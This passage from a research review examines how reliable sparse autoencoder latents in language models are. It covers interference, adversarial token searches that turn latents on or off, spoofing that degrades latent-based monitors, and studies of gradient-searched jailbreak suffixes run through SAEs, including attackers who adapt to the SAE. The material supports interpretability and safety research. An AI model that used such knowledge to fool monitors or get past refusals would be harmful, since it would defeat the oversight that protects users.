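where the sum, which runs over all the other features, is the interference. On ordinary inputs it stays small enough for the model to ignore.

An attacker can make the small terms add up. Suppose the model filters out readings below 0.2, and 40 unrelated features each overlap with w_j by 0.05. Raising one of these features by 0.15 adds only 0.0075 to the reading, but raising all 40 adds 0.3, so the model detects a feature that is absent.

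Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They made the features sparser, which leads a network to store more of them per dimension, and measured the damage from an attack one-tenth the size of a typical input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Conversely, adding attacked inputs to the training examples, known as adversarial training, made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension.

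In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) went further and predicted the attacks themselves. Their networks sorted inputs into 6, 30 or 90 classes, using a third as many dimensions as classes. The correct class was always the one with the most total evidence in the input, so they could confirm that an attack had fooled the network without changing the right answer.

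From each network's weights they calculated the perturbation δ that should best push an input from class j to class k:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Here W_e is the matrix that maps the input into the smaller space, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Because these directions overlap with those of other classes, the attack predicted by the formula also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. A standard gradient search found attacks whose cosine similarity to the predicted ones was 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that superposition was unnecessary, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

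The pattern also appeared in image classifiers, though less clearly. Stevinson and colleagues forced a vision transformer to represent ten kinds of image in two dimensions. The overlaps between class directions then predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial vulnerability but is not its only cause.

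Experiments with adversarial training suggest that vulnerability does not simply increase with the amount of superposition. If it did, this training should always reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found signs of a reduction in ResNet18, an image classifier, where SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features in networks that distinguish two classes, and cut it by up to 60% in networks that distinguish ten. Larger networks tended to gain features, while smaller ones tended to lose them.

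These findings are evidence against a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. They are weaker evidence against the mechanism, since Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on the degree of compression.

None of these networks is a language model. The attacks also made small changes to continuous inputs, whereas swapping a token replaces one input vector with another. An attack on a classifier counts as successful only if the network's answer changes, but in Li and colleagues' experiments the model usually gave the same main topic before and after the edit. Interference may have altered other parts of the model's activation, but the classifier results cannot establish this.

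Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for interference in language models. They compared the latents active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after an adjective, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents became inactive, although most should have stayed active because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The loss grew as the team added more adjectives.

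Bolik and colleagues tested whether interference could explain this by adding random mixtures of decoder directions to the activation for the bare noun. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive weights silenced about as many latents as real adjectives did. But real adjectives tended to silence more latents in deeper layers, and the random mixtures did not reproduce that trend. Each mixture had the same norm as the original activation, so the test provides little evidence about small shifts. They conclude that interference plausibly contributes but is not a sufficient explanation.

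### What each explanation implies

In a case study by Li and colleagues, a latent was active on "hurled" but became inactive when an unrelated word earlier in the sentence was replaced with "Mesozoic". Suppose Gemma's activation on "hurled" still carried the information that somebody threw something, and the latent's score had merely fallen below its cutoff. The encoder would then be at fault, and it would be wrong to infer that the model had lost the concept. It would also be wrong to infer that the model had gained a concept when a latent became active only because its score narrowly passed a rival's. Such changes are evidence only that a latent's score was close to a cutoff or to a rival's score.

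Now suppose that "Mesozoic" did disrupt how Gemma processed the rest of the sentence, and that the model's activation on "hurled" no longer carried the idea of throwing. The inactive latent would then correctly indicate that the model no longer represents a throw at that layer and position, even though the text still describes one. This may be an important finding for someone who wants to know what the model represents. A monitor that uses the latent to classify texts would fail in either case, because it would miss a text it was supposed to catch.

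Interference can also produce a result between these two. The encoder and the model's later layers both read the activation through dot products, so both receive the same interference. The later layers may filter it out while the encoder, whose cutoffs are in different places, lets it through. The latent is then accurate about what lies along its direction in the activation but misleading about what the model uses. This counts as a fault only if the researcher claims that the latent shows what the model uses.

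### Observations that would tell them apart

The simplest check is to look at the latent's score before the cutoff is applied. If the score on "hurled" fell from just above the cutoff to just below it, the encoder turned a small change into a large one. If it fell from far above the cutoff to far below zero, the activation must have changed substantially along the latent's encoder direction.

Bolik and colleagues ran this kind of check on the latents that adjectives silenced, and the results differed between models. In the Gemma models, most of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer had scores near zero on the noun. In Mistral 7B, nearly all of them had clearly negative scores, which suggests a larger change in the activation. GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

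The comparison is rough because "near zero" meant within one cutoff of zero for JumpReLU dictionaries and within 0.1 for others. A latent with a cutoff of 2 that dropped to a score of 0 would count as near zero, even though it had fallen by at least 2. Huang and colleagues measured the distance from the cutoff, which is more informative.

Even a large fall in the score may not mean that the activation has lost the concept, because the encoder row that produces the score may also respond to content unrelated to the latent's label. A separate probe for the concept would help, which for the "hurled" latent would be a classifier trained to detect descriptions of throwing from activations on the verb. If the probe still detected a throw after the edit, the activation would still carry the concept and the latent would have missed it. If the probe also failed, a change in the model would be the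 more likely explanation.

Artificial data allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows exactly which features are present. Bolik and colleagues built activations from known directions and compared an SAE's latents for two features presented separately with its latents for both together. By construction, adding one feature did not change the other, so any loss of latents came from the encoder. SAEs with enough latents kept nearly all the latents that were active for the separate features. Some SAEs of intermediate size, too small to represent every feature separately, lost latents and also activated new ones. The encoder alone can therefore cause this kind of instability, but the instability is not inevitable.

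In a real model, researchers can compare several dictionaries trained on the same layer. If Gemma no longer represented the throw, latents for throwing should stop firing in all of them, whereas a near-tie in one dictionary should not recur in the others. Researchers have to match latents by concept, because a shift in the activation will push some thin-margin latents over the cutoff in any dictionary. Matching takes care, because *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries. However, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that a large subset of latents is stable across runs.

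Bolik and colleagues also applied each dictionary to activations from earlier layers and looked for the latents that the adjective had turned off. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of these latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The model may have represented the concept early on and then moved to a different representation, in which case the latents' later inactivity is accurate. But each dictionary was trained on a later layer's activations, so its results on earlier layers are less certain than usual.

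To test whether the model uses what changed, which none of these checks shows, a researcher can run the original sentence, replace its activation on "hurled" with the one from the edited sentence, and see whether the model's later predictions change. If predictions that depend on the throw stay the same, the model probably still has the information it needs, and the latent's silence is misleading about what the model uses. If they change as though nobody had thrown anything, the latent's silence was accurate.

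## The argument that worst-case inputs do not matter on natural text

Hardly anyone writes "Office UITableView" in a headline by accident. A researcher who reads latents on ordinary headlines might therefore see no reason to care that such a token disrupts them. Written out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A label is a claim about how a latent behaves over some range of inputs. It makes no promise about every possible string of tokens.
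2. The researcher reads the latent on inputs from that range.
3. Nobody chose those inputs with the latents in view.
4. So failure rates on inputs that somebody searched for carry almost no weight.

For latents, this argument is mostly implicit in how researchers work. Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, describe the usual way to score a label, which is to test how well a language model can use it to predict the latent's activity in new contexts. If those contexts are ordinary text, a label can score well regardless of how the latent behaves on strings outside the sample. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, discuss connections inside a model that are by-products of superposition. They studied attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one specific example, mainly to avoid these connections. That strategy makes sense if most of the connections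 have little effect on any given example.

Some people have stated parts of the argument. Gorton and Lewis write that interference is small on data like a network's training data but can be significant in the worst case, although they aim to explain adversarial examples, not to defend latents. Li and colleagues accept that SAEs show promise in "co-operative contexts", where the provider and user of an explanation have similar incentives. Freiesleben and König's 2023 defence of saliency maps comes closest to the whole argument, but it concerns a different tool.

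### Why interference stays small on natural text

According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, interference does a network little harm when features are sparse, because sparse features are rarely present together. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 other features overlap with the direction of the feature being read, half of them by +0.05 and half by −0.05, and each is present at strength 1 on one token in a hundred. About ten are present at a time, and their contributions partly cancel, typically leaving interference of about 0.16. An attacker could raise this to 0.5 by picking ten features with positive overlaps. Ten features picked at random would all have positive overlaps only about once in a thousand times.

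Features in real text are not independent, which may strengthen the argument. Gorton and Lewis note that networks tend to overlap features that seldom occur together. If language models do the same, the worst interference comes from combinations that an attacker looks for but natural text rarely contains, such as a geological period in a report of a stabbing.

More training data would not remove the weakness. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. They point out that superposition can remain the best solution even with unlimited sparse data, which would leave the network vulnerable. A network can therefore be as good as its size allows on natural inputs and still fail badly on inputs chosen to attack it. This is probably the best reason to think that finding such inputs reveals little about ordinary use.

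There is also some evidence that attacked inputs produce unusual activations. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on an image classifier and found that attacked images activated 1.1 times as many latents as normal images near the start of the network, and two to four times as many after its third block. If language models behave similarly, a researcher could use the number of active latents to notice that an input lies outside the usual range. This wouldn't work for a TopK dictionary, where that number is fixed.

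The support from interference is incomplete, however, because interference that the model easily ignores may still push a latent below its cutoff if it was only slightly above it. When Huang and colleagues paraphrased text using ordinary sentences, about 24% of active latents in their Gemma dictionary became inactive.

### Fragile features that still predict

Image classifiers offer a second line of support. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, separated two properties that are easy to confuse. Let y be an image's correct class, written as +1 or −1, and let f(x) be some measurement of the image x. They call f useful if it agrees with the class on average:

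E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst small change δ that an attacker may make to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose f is always +1 or −1 and matches the class on 90% of natural images. Its average agreement is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can make f wrong on every image, the worst-case average is −1. The worst-case average cannot exceed the natural average, but a low worst-case average is compatible with almost any natural average.

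To test whether real classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog to a person but now carried the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

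When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new classifier correctly labelled 63.3% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. Visible features might explain a little of this accuracy, because an attack can make them slightly predictive of the new label. The team therefore ran a harder version in which each class always received the same wrong label, so anything the classifier learned from the visible shape of a dog would lower its accuracy. It still reached 43.7%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also predict the class of natural images.

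This is good evidence that a fragile signal can be informative. But some attacks seem to exploit no predictive pattern. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with similar results for random labels (62.0%) and weaker ones for fixed labels (33.4%). They then trained four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting points. If an attack had altered a pattern that predicts the class, it should have affected the copies too, since they had probably learned the same pattern.

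In about half of the successful cases of the weakest attack, which changed each pixel by at most 1 part in 255, the copies' outputs changed by less than 5% of the typical difference between images of the two classes. Crawford and colleagues call these cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network. There were almost none among attacks eight times as strong.

Crawford and colleagues also built attacks to fool one network but not its copies. Ordinary changes such as cropping, flipping and slight rotation returned about 86% of these images to their original class, whereas 95% of normally attacked images kept the false class. Classifiers trained on the network-specific attacks did no better than guessing on normal images (11.3% and 7.8% accuracy).

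A latent that a search can easily switch on might therefore be a useful but delicate indicator, or it might have a blind spot. Both possibilities are compatible with the natural-text argument, because natural inputs may rarely hit a blind spot. But the image results don't justify treating fragility as a sign of usefulness. Ilyas and colleagues knew their features were useful because they had measured accuracy on natural images, and we would need to measure a latent's usefulness in the same way.

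The analogy also raises a problem for labels. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found were invisible to people, and they conclude that if a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to humans and faithful to the model. Suppose a latent labelled "fraud" responds to a style of writing common in fraudulent emails. It could find fraud quite reliably in natural email, but an attacker could fool it by changing the style. The latent would be useful for sorting email but poor evidence that the model had recognised a fraud.

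### What a few spoofed inputs do to the evidence

The premise that nobody chose the inputs can be slightly false, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. The latent from the first section is active on 60% of texts that contain its concept and on 1% of those that do not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60. If 1% of texts contain the concept, then among 10,000 texts, 100 contain it and 60 of those activate the latent. Of the other 9,900, 99 activate it by mistake. An active latent therefore raises the probability that a text contains the concept from 1% to 60 in 159, or about 38%.

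Now suppose somebody makes the latent active on a share s of the innocent texts, and let f be its ordinary false-positive rate. The new false-positive rate is

P(active | concept absent) = s + (1 − s) · f

With s = 5% and f = 1%, the false activation rate is 5.95%, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.60 / 0.0595, or about 10. Among the same 10,000 texts there are now about 589 false activations, so an active latent is correct in only 60 of 649 cases, or about 9%.

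| Innocent texts spoofed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the concept, from 1% | Probability of the concept, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 38% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 1% | 30 | 23% | 97% |
| 5% | 10 | 9% | 91% |

The last column shows that spoofing does little harm when the concept is common. When the concept is rare, as deception and requests for help with a weapon presumably are, even occasional spoofing matters. The likelihood ratio halves once spoofed texts are about as frequent as ordinary false positives, so less spoofing is needed to weaken a very specific latent. If a latent's ordinary false-positive rate were 0.01%, its likelihood ratio would be 6,000, but spoofing 1% of innocent texts would reduce it to about 59.

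Whether 5% is realistic depends on who supplies the text. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the search switched on 56–64% of the silent latents that were among the most active on an unrelated text. At a success rate of 60%, someone would have to tamper with about 8% of innocent texts to spoof 5% of them. Users of a public chatbot could do this to flood a monitor with false alarms, but probably nobody has done it to a collection of old news articles. The natural-text argument therefore holds for the news articles, and the search results deserve almost no weight there.

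But the argument does not establish the 60% and the 1%. These figures have to come from measurements on natural text, and the examples used to label a latent do not show its sensitivity, as Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. A researcher can reject the adversarial failure rate as irrelevant and still not know how often the latent fails on ordinary text.

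### Jailbreaks routed through a dictionary

Li and colleagues attacked the latents. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) instead tests attacks on models whose activations have to pass through an SAE. The attacks were jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. Saiyed and colleagues used six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Without retraining the models, they replaced each activation at one intermediate layer with the SAE's reconstruction, so the later layers received only what the latents could express.

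The main attack added 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The attacker chose the tokens with the kind of gradient search that Li and colleagues adapted, and could run the search through the SAE. The median success rate across the six models fell from 55% to 19%, and the medians calculated from the individual models' results are nearly the same, at 53% and 20%. Against a second attack that used no gradients, the median fell from 19% to 10%.

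One interpretation supports the natural-text argument. The dictionary may have learned the directions active on natural text, while the added tokens acted through combinations that natural text rarely produces and that the reconstruction discarded as noise. The latents would then describe the model's normal operation well, and the attack would fall outside it.

The less favourable reading is that the added tokens did control the unmodified model, and the latents could not represent what controlled it. An analyst who read the latents to find out why the model complied would have missed the cause. This would matter a great deal to someone investigating strange behaviour, though hardly at all to someone studying how the model handles news articles.

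The effect of sparsity fits both readings. Tokens chosen to attack the unmodified Gemma 2 9B succeeded on it 77% of the time. When Saiyed and colleagues inserted dictionaries of different sparsity, the same tokens succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active latents per token, 14% with 68, and 21% with 310. Dictionaries with fewer active latents remove more of the attack, but a very sparse dictionary also removes more of everything else.

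The results for plain harmful requests, with no added tokens, are more informative. Nobody wrote these requests to target the latents, so they are natural text in the relevant sense. If the dictionaries captured natural activations well, the models should have responded much as they did without the reconstruction. Instead, the average share of requests that produced harmful output fell from 30.9% to 16.0%. For Gemma 2 9B it fell from 29.6% to 1.8%, while for Llama 3 8B it rose from 18.8% to 26.1%. The reconstruction clearly changes ordinary behaviour too, which is evidence against the favourable reading.

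Some of the apparent protection may come from the SAE making the models less competent. Saiyed and colleagues also tried 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts. When any response other than a refusal counted as a success, about 96% of attacks succeeded without the SAE and 97% with it. When a classifier had to judge the output harmful, the rates were 23% and 16%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. With the SAE, the models seem to have refused just as rarely but given somewhat less harmful answers, as one might expect if they had become worse at following instructions.

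Another possibility is that the added tokens are so fragile that almost any disturbance stops them from working. Saiyed and colleagues cite a defence that cut the same attack's success rate on another model, Vicuna, from 94% to 0% by adding random noise to the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. If noise of the same size as the SAE's reconstruction error protected the six models equally well, the result would be weak evidence about what the dictionaries capture. It would also help to compare the reconstruction error on requests with and without the added tokens, because the error should be much larger with them if the favourable reading is right.

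The most active latents on attack texts were mostly different from those on random texts. Saiyed and colleagues measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of these latents they shared by the number that appeared in either. Attack texts scored 0.36 against one another and random texts scored 0.33, so attack texts were about as alike as random texts are. This weakens Saiyed and colleagues' reading of the 0.36 as a sign that attacks converge on a shared set of latents. The score between attack texts and random texts was only 0.09, a more useful result because it suggests that the latents can at least show that an input is unusual.

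An attacker can also adapt to the SAE. Tokens chosen against the unmodified Gemma 2 9B succeeded 9% of the time once the main experiment's SAE was added, but tokens chosen with the SAE in place succeeded 38% of the time. The latents can therefore carry at least some harmful instructions found by a search. The overall result is weak evidence for the natural-text argument, and the change in responses to plain requests is a reason to doubt that these dictionaries model natural activations closely.

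### The weakest premise for each kind of claim

The premise that a label only makes a claim about inputs is doubtful for presence claims, which are about the model itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often receive similar label scores whether the language model's weights are trained or random. A model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, and an SAE can pick up patterns in those words. A label that works throughout natural text may therefore describe the text accurately without showing that the model has learned the concept.

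For claims that something is absent, the weakest premise is that the inputs come from the range the label covers. A latent might be labelled "deception" based on novels and news reports in which people lie to one another. An auditor who treats the latent's inactivity as evidence wants to know whether the model itself is deceiving a user, perhaps in the middle of a long programming task, and few of the labelling texts would resemble that. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* links current training objectives to poor performance on data unlike the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, recommend that people who want an SAE for chat start with one trained on general text and train it further on some chat data. An unusual situation might still produce familiar activations, and the latent would then work as normal, but somebody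 would have to check that the activations were familiar.

The same premise also fails for causal claims, because testing one means changing the latent, which creates an activation that the text didn't produce. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent to twice its maximum value, the model's later layers received an activation that natural text would probably never produce. So even if a latent is reliable on natural text, intervening on it may change more than the labelled concept.

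Researchers looking for leads often choose latents by how they respond to a particular set of texts. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes comparing an OpenAI model before and after harmful fine-tuning, starting with the latents whose activity differs most between the two versions. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, a difference large enough to have a 1 in 10,000 probability of arising by chance would still appear in about 13 of them. Some of the most striking latents may therefore be flukes, even though every input is natural.

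This is less of a problem for leads than it would be for the other claims, because a lead only has to suggest what to test next. Smith and colleagues found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing spurious correlations in low-quality datasets. Once a latent has pointed to a suspicious pattern, a researcher can look for that pattern directly in the dataset, without the latent.

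## How often latents fail without an adversary

Some of the experiments above included mild changes that were not designed to alter the latents. Replacing one word with a synonym altered about 30% of the list of active latents, and Huang and colleagues found that paraphrases often turned off rare latents but seldom common ones. Both changes leave a text's content largely unchanged. Researchers who rely on a latent's label usually assume that it also holds for new texts from other sources, and perhaps for the compressed copy of the model that a company releases.

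### New texts of the same kind

Tian and colleagues measured how often a latent is active on new text that closely resembles the text that activates it. They did this without using the latent's label. If they had asked a language model for texts about watermelons, and a latent labeled "watermelons" was inactive on some of them, the label might just be too broad.

For each latent they collected 15 snippets of text that activated it, mostly those that activated it most strongly. Each snippet contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Given these snippets with the activating tokens marked, GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new ones that shared their common traits and varied in the same ways. For a latent active on the word "resource" in programming text, one new snippet was a question about how to configure the resource directory of a web application. The latent's sensitivity is the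 share of new snippets that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically written label for the latent to the instructions made the new snippets less likely to activate it, apparently because many labels were too general.

The main test used a dictionary of about 1 million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that should have activated them. Twenty-three of these had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

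A latent's sensitivity matters most when its inactivity is used as evidence that a concept is absent. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio in favour of absence is about 10 if the inactive latent has a sensitivity of 0.9, but only 1.2 if its sensitivity is 0.2. Someone who reads only the labels cannot tell the two latents apart.

The low scores would mean little if GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had annotators compare 102 snippets with real examples for a latent, without knowing where each snippet came from. The annotators judged 79% of the 62 generated snippets that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real snippets that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. Most of the failures therefore seem genuine. With only 24 real snippets, though, a single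 different judgement would move the 83% by four points, so the near-match is partly luck.

Failures were more common in snippets where five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the latent. These made up around 30% of the generated snippets. Eight latents with excellent labels had a sensitivity of zero, and the lack of preceding text may explain three of these cases.

Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with 1 million. The decline also appeared in seven types of smaller dictionary, and it remained when Tian and colleagues corrected for how often the latents were active. This is a drawback because people build wide dictionaries to find latents for specific concepts that narrow dictionaries lack.

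Tian and colleagues also found that, at a given width, dictionaries with more active latents per token had higher average sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found the reverse for rare latents. The results probably differ because Tian and colleagues started mostly from each latent's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above the cutoff, however weak. A latent can be dependable on texts similar to those that activate it most strongly but much less dependable on texts that activate it only weakly.

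The published averages are probably too high for a latent picked at random, because most latents were filtered out before testing. Of 10,000 latents sampled from the main dictionary, 2,061 remained. To pass the filter, a latent had to be active often enough to supply 15 snippets from 2 million tokens and stay active on at least 90% of its snippets after they were shortened. In the comparison of dictionary widths, the filter excluded 51% of latents from the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% from the largest.

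Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour simple latents. It also removes latents that have already shown some instability, since they stopped activating in more than one snippet in ten when the earlier text was cut, even though the activating word and its neighbours remained. Some of them probably should have stopped, because a latent may track a subject introduced a paragraph earlier. But they would be risky to interpret on short texts, and the averages exclude them.

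Even if a latent scores perfectly on this test, its sensitivity to the concept in its label could be far lower than its measured sensitivity. For example, a latent labelled "harmful requests" might activate only on requests about illegal drugs. Given examples about drugs, GPT-4.1-mini would write more of them, so the latent would score well even though it would not activate on a request for help building a bomb.

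### Data from other sources

The most favourable evidence on larger changes comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which used latents from a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to classify properties of texts. The latents had similar F1 scores (which count both missed and false detections) on three datasets with very different content, but they received new labels for each dataset before scoring. The result suggests that latents pick out recognisable properties in unfamiliar data, but a label written for one kind of text may be wrong for another.

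In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question from the information available. They selected the latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, then tested them on four other kinds of question without adapting them to each. On SQuAD, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%.

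Results on the other datasets varied widely. At the deeper of two layers, several latents detected equations that could not be solved because a variable was unknown. A few did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

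The dictionary often contained a good latent for the new dataset, but it was not one of those selected on SQuAD. Heindrich and colleagues therefore blame the usual way of searching for latents as well as the dictionaries. Whichever is at fault, a latent that someone has already chosen and labelled "unanswerable question" may still fail when they use it on other data.

### A test on harmful requests

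In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harmful user intent, a concept closer to safety monitoring. They tested how well classifiers that take latents as input could detect it, including in requests unlike those used for training.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from different sources, including harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. Smith and colleagues made both sets harder by wrapping some harmful requests in jailbreaks and making some alarming requests harmless with an added instruction. For instance, the instruction might be to count the words in a harmful request in the training set, and to copy one in capital letters in the shifted set. The jailbreaks also differed between the two sets, so a classifier could not succeed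 by memorising them.

A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half of the gap, and the best single latent then came close to the probe in some cases. Classifiers using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on new requests from the training sources, but distinctly worse on the shifted data.

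Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions, which draw on all the active latents. On new requests from the training sources, these probes scored only 0.002 below probes on the original activations. On the shifted set, the gap was 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with the one trained further on chat data. The error term therefore contained information about harmful intent that mattered much more on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones, so testing the dictionary only on familiar requests would not have revealed the problem.

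These data include jailbreaks, one of which came from a gradient search, so they are not quite natural text. But nobody chose any of the requests to disrupt the dictionary, which means the failures do not depend on an attack against it.

The latents also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too, because the probes might otherwise have relied on the same differences.

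### What the failed classifiers show

After this and other negative results, the DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether the decomposition is good. Marks argued that even if a dictionary split activations completely into understandable latents, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. Marks would prefer tests in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use.

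A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested that a good dictionary could fail such a test because the model may have a concept that is close to harmful intent but does not quite match the researchers' definition. A latent for that concept would describe the model accurately and still misclassify some of the researchers' examples.

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, answered that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap implies the dictionary did not capture the right concepts. Harmful intent might not be a real concept in the model, or the SAEs might be poor. Smith and colleagues are also unsure, in hindsight, whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on shifted data.

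Marks's objection is convincing for the classifiers that used one latent or a small group. It is weaker against the results for probes on reconstructions, because those probes could use everything the dictionary had kept. A complete dictionary would have preserved the information about harmful intent, but this one lost some of it on unfamiliar requests. Marks agrees that poor reconstruction is a limitation of SAEs in particular.

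### Why the gap varies

Classifiers that use latents sometimes hold up better than linear probes on shifted data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector of personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To protect users' privacy, the developers trained their classifiers on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones. Classifiers that used latents from Llama 3.1 8B kept more of their recall, the share of personal details they found, than classifiers that used the activations directly.

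Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the method, offers several possible reasons for the difference from earlier work. Its dictionary was fairly small, at 32,768 latents, the task was to classify each token instead of a whole request, and much of the text was in Japanese. On English data alone, the latents had no advantage. Because the classifiers combined many latents, their success suggests that the latents together carried useful information over to the real messages, though some individual latents may still be unreliable.

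*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) proposes that latents and linear probes can both fail on unfamiliar data because familiar concepts may appear in new combinations. Its toy example has three concepts, two of which are present at a time. Training includes the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. An SAE could not reconstruct the missing combination, even when its training included the correct latent values. Sparse coding, which runs a new search for each activation to find the few directions that best account for it, recovered all three concepts.

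The toy example suggests that the weak part of an SAE is its encoder, which applies one fixed multiplication and cutoff to every activation. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions. A probe for another concept may therefore not do as well as the near-perfect probe for harmful intent.

Changing how SAEs are trained has narrowed the gap between classifiers on latents and classifiers on the original activations a little. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." during SAE training, then trained classifiers on the latents and tested them on eight shifted datasets. With 20 active latents per token, the average AUROC rose by 1.48% for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and by 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers on the original activations still did better for both models.

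With 20 active latents, masking also made it less common for a specific latent to activate in place of a general one, as the latent for "short" did in Gemma 2 2B. On a score where 100 means that this never happens, Gemma's dictionary rose from 90.8 to 94.6. With 80 active latents, the score fell from 99.0 to 97.3. The improvement on shifted data comes only from the sparsest setting, where masking generally helped most, so it may not extend to dictionaries with more active latents. The experiments also do not include a search for disruptive tokens, although an SAE trained on damaged sentences might be less vulnerable to one.

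### The same text in a compressed model

Latents can also change when the text stays the same. Companies often compress a model before release through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They usually check the compressed model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether latents survive quantization.

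Duan ran the original and the compressed model on the same tokens, read both with the same SAE, and calculated the correlation between each latent's values in the two runs. A latent survived if the correlation was above 0.9. It was degraded if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was lower. The results for Gemma 2 2B cover the 7,144 latents that were active on more than one token in a thousand:

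| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

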